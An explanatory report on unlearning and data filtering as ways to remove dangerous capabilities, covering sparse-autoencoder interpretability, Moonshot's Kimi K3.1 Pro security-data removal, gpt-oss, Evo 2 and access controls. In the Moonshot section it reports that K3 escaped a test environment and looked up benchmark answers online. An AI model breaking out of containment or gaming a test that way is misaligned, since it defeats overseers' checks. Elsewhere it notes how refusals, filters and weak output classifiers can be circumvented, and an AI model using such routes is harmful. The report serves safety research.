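| One article | Ghosal and colleagues | Most facts found only there | Little loss of related facts | Resisted in the *Harry Potter* test |
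| A school subject | Shilov and colleagues, biology | Ability to predict text on the subject | About 5 or 6% more computing | As slow as after strict filtering |
| A hazardous field | Jin and colleagues, biology in Qwen3.5 | Most of the lead over guessing | Five points on MMLU, mostly in nearby sciences | More than half returned without the extra experts |
| A broad task | *SCALPEL*, common sense | About 40% of the score | Almost a quarter of the average score | Not tested |
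| An intent | Ronchetti, small Qwen3.5 | Willingness to answer, but little knowledge | One point on MMLU | Too little removed to tell |

The rows use different models and measures, so they don't form a single scale. The best results come from units that a document label can capture, such as an article, a language or an academic subject, and from methods that separated the material while the model was first learning it. Overlap with what the developer wants to keep appears to matter more than the size of the unit. Spanish is an enormous body of knowledge, yet it separated well from English, probably because the two languages share so few words. In *SCALPEL*, removing arithmetic seems to have harmed the other tasks less than removing common sense did, although both are broad abilities.

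For some abilities, there may be no suitable forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) limits its definition of unlearning to cases where removing a well-defined part of the training data gives a meaningful model to compare with. This excludes, for example, edge detection, which an image model can learn from almost any picture. Debugging is probably another example.

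## Whether networks contain separable units: evidence from interpretability

In the removal experiments, researchers tried to remove a unit that people had chosen, such as biology or translation. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, can start from the network instead. If a network's abilities are already divided into parts, a developer could find the parts that make up a capability and delete them. So far, researchers have found many patterns that match human concepts, but which patterns they find depends heavily on the settings of their tools.

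### More features than neurons

The obvious candidates for parts are neurons, the individual values that make up a layer's activity. Unfortunately, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, or a particular mix of neurons, instead of a neuron of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write a layer's activity x as

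x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each f is a feature's direction, each a is the strength at which that feature is present, and *m* is much larger than the number of neurons. Most of the strengths are zero at any moment.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1 and along either of the others gives −0.5. A later layer that treats negative values as zero can therefore recover the correct value for all three. When two features are present together, each measures only 0.5, so the arrangement works best if features rarely occur together. Deleting either neuron would damage at least two of the three features.

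A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to recover these directions. It turns the activity x into a long list z of feature strengths, mostly zeros, and then rebuilds x from a dictionary of learned directions. The standard training objective is to minimise the average, over a large amount of text, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second adds up the feature strengths, and λ determines how much this total counts. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary in advance and name each feature after the text that activates it.

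This objective can favour the wrong parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features could have one for each colour and each shape, while a dictionary with nine could have one for each combination. The table adds numbers to this example, assuming that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1, and that every direction in the dictionary has length 1.

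| Dictionary | Active features for a blue square | Rebuilding error | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | "Blue" at 1, "square" at 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Nine features | "Blue square" at 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

The dictionary with nine features scores better, even though the network itself keeps colour and shape apart.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier case involving base64, a way of writing computer data as plain text. A single base64 feature became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Similarly, a developer looking for exploit writing might find one feature in a small dictionary and dozens in a large one, for exploits against browsers, routers and other targets.

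In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some cases of a general one. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". Because "lion" always begins with L, the autoencoder can lower the total activation of its features by using the "lion" feature to represent both the word and its first letter. The L feature then does not activate on "lion", an exception that is hard to predict from its label.

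*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes how to measure feature splitting and absorption using the first letters of words. To detect splitting, the researchers predicted a word's first letter from the single most useful feature, then from the best two, and so on. If adding a feature suddenly improved the prediction, the letter's feature had split. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones, where fewer features are active at once. Absorption could undermine a removal. If a developer switched off a general "exploit" feature, the model might still attack one familiar program because a narrower feature had absorbed that case.

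### The search for canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides further). To test for completeness, they trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of the small language model GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the smaller dictionary had been missing information, while a rise meant that the added features duplicated information it already held.

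Features of the first kind mostly had directions unlike any in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and set the cut-off at 0.7. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on text where this feature was active than on other text, twice the increase for the second-smallest dictionary, which had the feature.

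To test whether features are atomic, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the features in a dictionary of 49,152. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts and asked to pick the feature from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 entries, which suggests that the features in large dictionaries are partly combinations of those in smaller ones.

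Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. Their evidence that the features aren't atomic is weaker than their evidence that the sets are incomplete. The second autoencoder captured only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein feature may contain a part specific to Einstein, which is exactly what a developer would need to delete to remove knowledge of him. The study also covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

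Dictionaries of the same size can also differ because training starts from random values. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, changing only these starting values. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports less consistency, with often fewer than half of features staying the same.

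The unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' study mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments. Switching them off did little harm, even when the researchers switched off four times as many of them as stable ones. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run. The autoencoders had divided that region differently each time, so a developer might do better to target a whole region than a single feature. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a way to identify stable features that needs only one training run. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to reappear than isolated ones.

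### Testing the tool on known units

Unstable features might mean that the network has no fixed units or that autoencoders are bad at finding them. Korznikov and colleagues tested the second possibility on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best type recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Because the autoencoders missed most of the features known to exist, a failure to find units in a real model is weak evidence that it has none.

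Sensible labels are also weak evidence. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on an automated test of how well a description predicts when a feature is active, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. A feature can have a convincing label even if the autoencoder barely learned its direction.

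### Circuits that several tasks share

Researchers call a set of components that together produce some behaviour a circuit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the circuits a medium-sized GPT-2 uses for two simple tasks. In the first, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name. In the second, it gives the colour of one object from a list. The circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads, the components that move information between words, so deleting the circuit for names would probably also damage the model's answers about colours.

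It is unclear how far this generalises. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews that comparison along with later work, in which researchers found the names circuit again under reworded prompts, but with extra connections. It concludes that researchers should assume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting. A developer would therefore have to identify the components behind exploit writing and also find out which other tasks use them.

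Two small parts of a network can also combine to do something that neither does alone. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes one part of a small model that responds to the word "it" and another that responds to verbs such as "is". Together they detect phrases like "it is". The verb part and a third part together do mostly the same job, so the model might still detect the phrase if someone deleted only the "it" part.

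### Switching features off

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) made an early attempt to remove knowledge through features. They used the biology questions from WMDP and two small Gemma models from Google. To be sure a model knew an answer, they kept only the questions it got right in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 for the first model.

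One feature in that model responded to text about evolution, mutation and adaptation. It was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, especially on the correct answer. When Farrell and colleagues set the feature to zero, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. It switched to a wrong answer, with equal confidence, only when they forced the feature down to about −20, although a feature's strength is never negative in normal use.

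Finding a feature does not show that a capability needs it. This feature was active, on topic and easy to interpret, but the model could answer without it. Forcing it to −20 adds a strong push in the opposite direction, so the wrong answer shows only that such a push can disrupt the model. Pushing in randomly chosen directions whenever the selected features became active worked about as well in the same model, but much less well in the second model.

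A feature can be dispensable because another feature does the same work. A tester who switched off the two one at a time would see no change and wrongly conclude that neither matters. Such duplication may be common. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features contributing most to a model's activity were also the most likely to have near-duplicates and were harder to interpret. To show that a feature is necessary, a tester has to disable it and confirm that the capability stays gone under all the conditions and attempts to recover it that the removal claim covers.

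By intervening on several features at once, Farrell and colleagues lowered the WMDP score about as much as RMU did, but they reduced performance more on unrelated multiple-choice questions. Their method also didn't change the weights, so all the knowledge remained in the model. They concluded that feature-based unlearning would need either much better autoencoders or a much better way of using them.

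*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses these features differently. It selects features that are active more often and more strongly on virology abstracts than on general biology. It then fine-tunes the model's weights so that these features show little activity on virology text, while the model's activity on general biology stays close to the original. The table gives results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

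| Version of the model | WMDP biology | School and college biology | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| After RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% |
| After CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% |

CRISP lowered the WMDP score further than RMU did and caused about a third as much damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. This is some evidence that using features can help a developer keep a removal closer to its intended boundary. The same model's cybersecurity score fell from 41% to 29%, while its computer science score fell by only one point. But the computer science exam covered school and college material, so it doesn't measure whether the model could still write and debug programs as well as before.

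Suppressing a capability can produce test scores as low as removing it. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a drop on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, using a method that redirected the model's activity while it ran and left its weights unchanged. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) took models that had gone through several well-known unlearning methods and fine-tuned them on WMDP biology questions, excluding those reserved for testing. None of the methods prevented the models from relearning the subject.

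Some newer work no longer aims at removal. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIA, in which a simple classifier monitors the model's features as it generates text. If the classifier detects the forbidden subject, the system answers "I don't know". On one small model, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 32.8% to 0%, which is far below what guessing would achieve because the system doesn't pick an option. Accuracy on general knowledge fell by half a point.

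ARIA also withstood rewording, repeated attempts and further fine-tuning of the model. The alarm was attached in all these tests, but anyone with the weights could run the model without it, so ARIA is a form of suppression.

The researchers also looked into some false alarms on harmless questions. One feature behind them responded to confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the cybersecurity examples. The classifier had partly learned the style of the forget set, and the features made this easy to see. An ordinary unlearning method could make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

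### Dividing the weights

Autoencoders describe a model's activity, which is the result of its computation. Bushnaq and colleagues instead divided up the weights that do the computing. Their method, called VPD, writes each matrix of weights W as a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction, v, in the layer's input and adds to one direction, u, in its output. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs for each token. To check the predictions, the training procedure turns the other pieces up or down in many combinations, including some that an algorithm selects to do as much damage as possible. If the predictions are right, the model's output should barely change.

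This check discourages splitting one mechanism into several. Suppose the model has one mechanism for squares, but the method produces separate copies for blue squares and red squares. When the model processes a blue square, the red-square copy counts as unneeded, so leaving it on should be harmless. But it would add much the same output a second time and make the result wrong.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with 67 million weights. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 were ever used, and the model needed about 205 for a typical token. They then repeated this with half, twice and four times as many pieces. By a slightly different count, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders, the number in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

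The pieces didn't match the divisions in the model's architecture. Several attention heads in one layer attended to the previous word because of a single pair of pieces spread across them. Removing one piece of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent words, and removing any other piece of its kind did not. This showed that the piece was necessary for the behaviour, though the behaviour was a very simple one. Someone who treated the most obvious attention head as the unit and removed it would have left part of the behaviour in place.

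Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning disturbed unrelated text more than the edit did. They had picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to it, so most abilities would probably be harder to edit.

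There are other reasons for caution. When the researchers kept only the pieces the model supposedly needed, it predicted text only about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal wrecked the output. The model is also tiny, so it's too early to tell whether the method would find stable pieces in a model that can write exploits.

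### Two readings of the evidence

One way to read these results is that networks have no natural units. There would then be many equally good ways to divide up a network's competence, so every boundary would be the developer's choice. Another reading is that networks do have stable parts, as assumed in the quanta model, but current tools are inadequate and better methods will find them.

If networks have no natural units, different methods should continue to divide them differently, even as the methods improve. Removing a capability would always damage neighbouring capabilities or leave part of the target behind, and redrawing the boundary would only change which neighbours were damaged. The results with different dictionary sizes and the sharing of circuits between tasks both fit this view.

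If the tools are at fault, their results should agree more as the tools improve. Deleting the parts they find should harm only the tasks that use those parts, and the model should relearn the lost ability no faster than a model that never had it would learn it. The steady number of pieces in VPD fits this reading. So do the features that reappear in nearly every run, although the same tool could repeat the same mistake.

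The artificial data is a reason not to treat today's failures as final, and there has been some progress since. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) changed the standard design and got more consistent features and lower reconstruction error. They also proved that separate training runs will give nearly the same features under certain conditions, one of which is that no two features always occur together. If every text that involved taking control of a crashed program also involved debugging, the guarantee would not cover those two skills, even if the network handled them separately.

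Neither reading has much evidence yet at the scale that matters for removal. The stable parts found so far mostly concern words, phrases and grammar in small models, and nobody has shown that a dangerous capability corresponds to a stable set of parts. Developers don't have to wait for an answer, because training methods such as GRAM create separate modules whether or not the network would have formed them on its own.

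Even perfect interpretability tools might leave the developer to decide much of what counts as one capability. A part that detects "it is" is far smaller than anything a developer would promise to remove, so someone would still have to decide which of many thousands of parts belong to exploit writing. Good tools would show what else each part does, and therefore which other abilities the model would lose under each possible boundary.

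Researchers could test the two readings by having two teams use different methods to look for debugging in the same model. Each team would delete the parts it found from its own copy, and the teams would compare which tasks each copy could no longer do. If debugging is a natural unit and both methods are good enough to find it, the two copies should fail at nearly the same tasks.

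## What developers have said they removed from released models

Developers who remove a capability from a model before releasing it have to decide what that capability includes, whether or not the network has a natural boundary around it. Moonshot AI has given an unusually full public account of doing this. On October 23, 2026, it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, said it had removed security material from the model's training, and reported how well the model wrote exploits with and without that removal. It released the weights in November, and anyone can now download them from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

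### What Moonshot AI took out

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows the basic text-prediction stage. Much of this post-training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The practice covered hundreds of fields at once.

As this training grew, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the improvement to security text in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a more selective mix of material. For the public release, Moonshot removed both the text and the tasks but kept the ordinary tasks in writing and debugging programs.

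To measure the effect, Moonshot compared two versions trained by the same recipe, one with the security material and one without. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, describes the company's internal test, xdev-bench-hard. Its tasks reproduce real flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim and JavaScriptCore, which runs web-page code in Apple's Safari. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three tries to write an exploit that runs code of its choosing in an isolated environment, then retrieve a hidden piece of text. There is no strict limit on time or tokens. Maier adds that the flaws were recent and that the software's usual protections were on.

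Constantin (2026) reports the results, including those for a rival open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Solved within three attempts | Failed | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% | 18 |
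| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% | 19 |

The last column is inferred. If each score is a simple count of tasks, a test with fewer than 200 tasks could produce all four percentages only if the number of tasks were a multiple of 21. If there were exactly 21, the model completed two fewer tasks after the removal. Antipov attributes the 9.5-point drop to the filtering, but two training runs that differ only in their random settings could easily differ by two tasks. The rise from K3's 7 tasks to 17 is much harder to explain by chance.

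Taken at face value, the removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but the model still solved about nine tenths as many as it would have without the removal. K3.1 Pro gained almost 48 points over K3, and would have gained 57 without the removal. If attempts are independent, a fourth attempt would raise the released model's score to about 89%, nearly matching the unfiltered version's score with three attempts.

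### Why so much of the ability stayed

According to Antipov, Moonshot estimates that general improvements in programming, debugging and persistence over long sequences of actions make a model better at security tasks even when nobody trains it to attack.

Independent test scores from the launch fit this explanation. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, compares K3 with K3.1 Pro. The score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model completes practical jobs at a computer's command line, but only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The extra training had mostly improved work in which a model inspects files, edits code, runs it and responds to failures, and writing an exploit is largely that kind of work.

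The design of Moonshot's test may have understated the loss. Readers learn from security literature where flaws tend to occur and what an attacker can do with them. The hint may have supplied part of that knowledge, so a test without it might have shown a larger drop. The flaws were also recent, so write-ups of them may have been missing from both versions' training data.

Two other things may explain why the ability stayed. As Maier describes it, Moonshot removed data from mid-training and reinforcement learning, but not from pretraining. K3.1 Pro may therefore have kept whatever K3 had learned about security from the open web. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their models' data from the start of pretraining. Moonshot's filter may also have missed security content in ordinary programming text, such as notes about fixed bugs.

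A knowledge test could help separate these explanations from Moonshot's. If general skill is enough, K3.1 Pro might do poorly on questions about attack techniques and still write exploits. If it answers those questions as well as the unfiltered version does, the filtering removed little knowledge, and the experiment provides little evidence of how much exploit writing depends on it.

### Three claims in one announcement

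Constantin's headline refers to a cut in hacking skills, and AsiaOne's, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), refers to ability. But Moonshot made three claims in its announcement, and each needs different evidence: it removed data, this reduced a capability, and the release does not extend the frontier.

The claim about data describes what Moonshot did, and it could be entirely true even if the filtering did not reduce the model's ability to hack. To check it, outsiders would need to see the training data, or at least the filter's rules and a sample of what it caught. They would also need to know how Moonshot handled borderline material.

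The capability fell by 9.5 points compared with the version that had the security material, but rose by almost 48 points compared with K3, which people could already download. The first comparison is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether filtering works, and the second for a company deciding how soon to patch its servers.

A model that solves 81% of such tasks plainly has the capability, so neither comparison supports a claim that K3.1 Pro lacks it. Antipov reports that Moonshot did not intend to remove the model's skill at analysing vulnerabilities entirely. Fine-tuning may also undo the reduction. Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot tried to weaken.

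The third claim is about rank. Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted by AsiaOne. According to Maier, the company supports this by stating that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Other developers' releases can make such a claim true or false, and it does not limit how capable a model can be. In July, CAISI placed K3 well behind the leading models at developing exploits. Three months later, K3's successor solved well over twice as many of Moonshot's tasks as K3 had, yet both models could meet Moonshot's aim as long as some closed models stayed ahead.

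The removal's largest effect may have been on K3.1 Pro's rank among open-weight models. On Moonshot's 21-task test, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash by one task, while the released version fell one task short of it.

An attacker may also get more from a slightly weaker open model that nobody monitors than from a stronger closed one, so ranking below a closed model is limited reassurance. According to Maier, Moonshot replies that open weights also help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that capability should spread gradually. This is a good argument for keeping the ability to find and fix flaws, but a weaker one for keeping the last steps of an exploit, even though penetration testers use those too.

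### What outsiders have tested

Artificial Analysis (2026), which produced Franzen's figures, runs a Cyber Index that combines three tests of defensive work. Models search source code for flaws, reproduce them and patch them without breaking the program, but they don't have to produce a working exploit. According to Franzen, K3.1 Pro scored 64% and K3 scored 41%. A version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 57%, so the two Chinese models rank in the opposite order when they are tested on finding and fixing flaws instead of exploiting them.

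One of the three tests is fairly close to exploit writing. It has 131 tasks, each from a different open-source project, in which the model has to discover a memory flaw, reproduce it and patch it. K3 scored 58% and K3.1 Pro 95%. Reproducing a flaw is also a step toward an exploit, and the filtered model can evidently do it. These results can't show how much the filter reduced the model's usefulness to defenders, because the comparison doesn't include the unfiltered version.

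Results published since the weights came out have mostly measured general ability. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, from December 2026, reports that the model took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a closed US model. On a separate general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points. The 93-day figure is close to the three-month lag in Moonshot's claim about the frontier, but it doesn't measure exploit writing.

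Because the weights are public, independent testers could do a proper check by running K3.1 Pro on fresh flaws, then fine-tuning it on security text and measuring how quickly its success rate rises. They couldn't repeat the with-and-without comparison unless Moonshot shared the other version. They would also need to examine how the model got each answer because, according to Constantin, K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

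### OpenAI's gpt-oss and other filtered releases

OpenAI had made a similar statement a year earlier, when it released two open-weight language models under the name gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes filtering harmful content out of the pretraining data, with a focus on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The company reused a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o.

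OpenAI also tried to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become in an attacker's hands. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as harmful as they could make it. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises that require retrieving a hidden piece of text from a vulnerable system.

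The altered models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. gpt-oss might have raised biological capability slightly compared with other open-weight models. OpenAI's claim, like Moonshot's, was partly about how its model ranked against others.

Moonshot compared its model with an unfiltered twin but did not establish how easily the lost ability would return. OpenAI worked hard to bring out dangerous abilities but gave no results for an unfiltered twin, so its tests show roughly how far an attacker could get but not whether the filter made a difference. gpt-oss might have stayed below o3 even without a filter. The web browsing also gave the model a way around the filter.

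In February 2025, the Arc Institute released Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes rather than text. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of the training data and checked that the model predicted them poorly. The boundary of what they excluded is unusually clear because biologists classify viruses by host.

Fine-tuning could still restore some of the missing ability. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen. It also gained a weak ability to identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, although that virus was not in the fine-tuning data.

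The table compares these releases with the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, which are public as research tools.

| Release | Unit named | Unit acted on | Unit tested | What the developers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber capability | Security text and reinforcement-learning tasks | Working exploits for recent flaws | Weights; scores with and without the removal |
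| gpt-oss | Hazardous biosecurity knowledge | Pretraining documents caught by a filter | Biological threat tasks and hacking exercises, after hostile fine-tuning | Weights; scores beside those of other models |
| Evo 2 | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | Genomes of those viruses | Prediction of viral sequences and the effects of mutations | Weights; training data; test results |
| Deep Ignorance models | Biology knowledge that stands in for weapons knowledge | Documents caught by a blocklist, with or without a classifier | Knowledge questions, before and after fine-tuning | Weights; details of the filter; scores with and without it |

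With Evo 2 and the Deep Ignorance models, the developers came closest to naming, removing and testing for the same thing, a body of data or knowledge. The developers also promised the least, since nobody claimed that these models were unable to help an attacker. Moonshot and OpenAI tested things that an attacker would want to do. Their results are better evidence of how dangerous the models are, but are harder to link to the documents that the companies removed.

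### Thresholds that name outcomes

Companies' safety frameworks mostly define dangerous capabilities by what attackers could do, so companies have good reason to test for that. The frameworks set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Companies revise them often, but in the 2025 versions a threshold can be very different from anything a filter acts on.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model reached the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gave novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. For cybersecurity, a model reached "High" if it removed existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

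Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its 2025 versions, set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain such weapons and use them. It had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, although the company committed to investigating the danger. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defined its thresholds most directly by consequences. Its threshold for the same weapons was uplift to people with low to medium resources that would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale, and its threshold for cyberattacks was similar.

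Filtering documents can prevent these outcomes only when an attack depends on the removed knowledge and the attacker can't get it elsewhere. K3.1 Pro's exploit writing seems to have depended only partly on the removed material. The outcome for gpt-oss stayed below the threshold, but it's unclear whether the filter helped.

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold does not bind Moonshot, but applying it to K3.1 Pro shows a gap in the existing tests. The last part of the threshold requires a model both to discover flaws and to exploit them. Moonshot's test gave the model a hint about each flaw, so the 81% result mainly reflects exploitation. Artificial Analysis's tests required it to discover flaws but never to exploit them fully. K3.1 Pro did well on both sets of tests, and a test that combined the two tasks could show whether it can discover and exploit flaws unaided.

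Governments may draw the line differently. AsiaOne reports that China proposed export controls about a week before the K3.1 Pro announcement. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI-assisted tools for discovering vulnerabilities. These rules would treat discovering flaws as a sensitive capability in itself, whereas Moonshot considers it one of the reasons to publish the weights.

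## Limits on intent and tool use instead of removal

Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights, so before publishing them it had to remove any capability it wanted to keep from attackers. Developers that keep their weights private can restrict use instead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave much of the ability to attack computers in their strongest models and limit who can use it, for what work and with which tools.

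### Why intent is a poor target for training

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. The right answer is the same for both. A developer can change the weights so that the model gives nobody the answer, or gives it only after certain prompts, but users write the prompts, and the model can't distinguish a false job title from a true one. A user can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

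Investigators also have trouble judging intent. Anthropic said that in 2026 it had disrupted several possible plots by scientists whose research could have helped develop biological weapons. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not tell whether the work was legitimate but stopped it anyway, because missing a real plot could have had severe consequences.

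Training a model to refuse also leaves the ability in place, as figures in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) show. OpenAI measured how often its models respond to advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model, and the two Cyber models are for approved security teams.

| Model | Requests completed |
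|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the usual guardrails | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer guardrails | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The outer guardrails are separate software that screens requests. Switching them off made almost no difference here, so Sol's own training was enough to produce nearly all the refusals. Yet with those guardrails off, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench within the standard 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. Sol evidently attempts those tasks, even though it refuses most requests in the other test. OpenAI rates both models "High" for cybersecurity capability. The company could accurately say that Sol rarely helps with advanced attacks, but not that it can't write exploits.

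### Checking the user instead of the request

Wybitul proposes that developers stop guessing at intent and verify who is asking. The system would work as follows:

1. Experts divide a subject into categories by how often each piece of knowledge serves harmful and harmless ends.
2. The developer chooses a check for each sensitive category.
3. As the model writes an answer, the system identifies its category and looks up whether the user has passed the check.
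4. If not, the system refuses and names the missing check, or, when it is unsure about the category, logs the exchange for review.

In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone. Users need proof of identity to get protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, and a biosafety certificate to get details of viral surface proteins. Experts still have to decide where each category ends, as they do when filtering training data, but they can correct a mistake without retraining the model.

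Identifying the category is technically the hardest step. A developer could train a separate model for each level of access, which is robust but expensive. It could also keep each subject in its own module, somewhat as GRAM does, and check the user's credentials whenever a module switches on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge in it. Nobody had tested this design when Wybitul proposed it. The practical choice is a classifier that checks the model's output, but such classifiers are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the difference.

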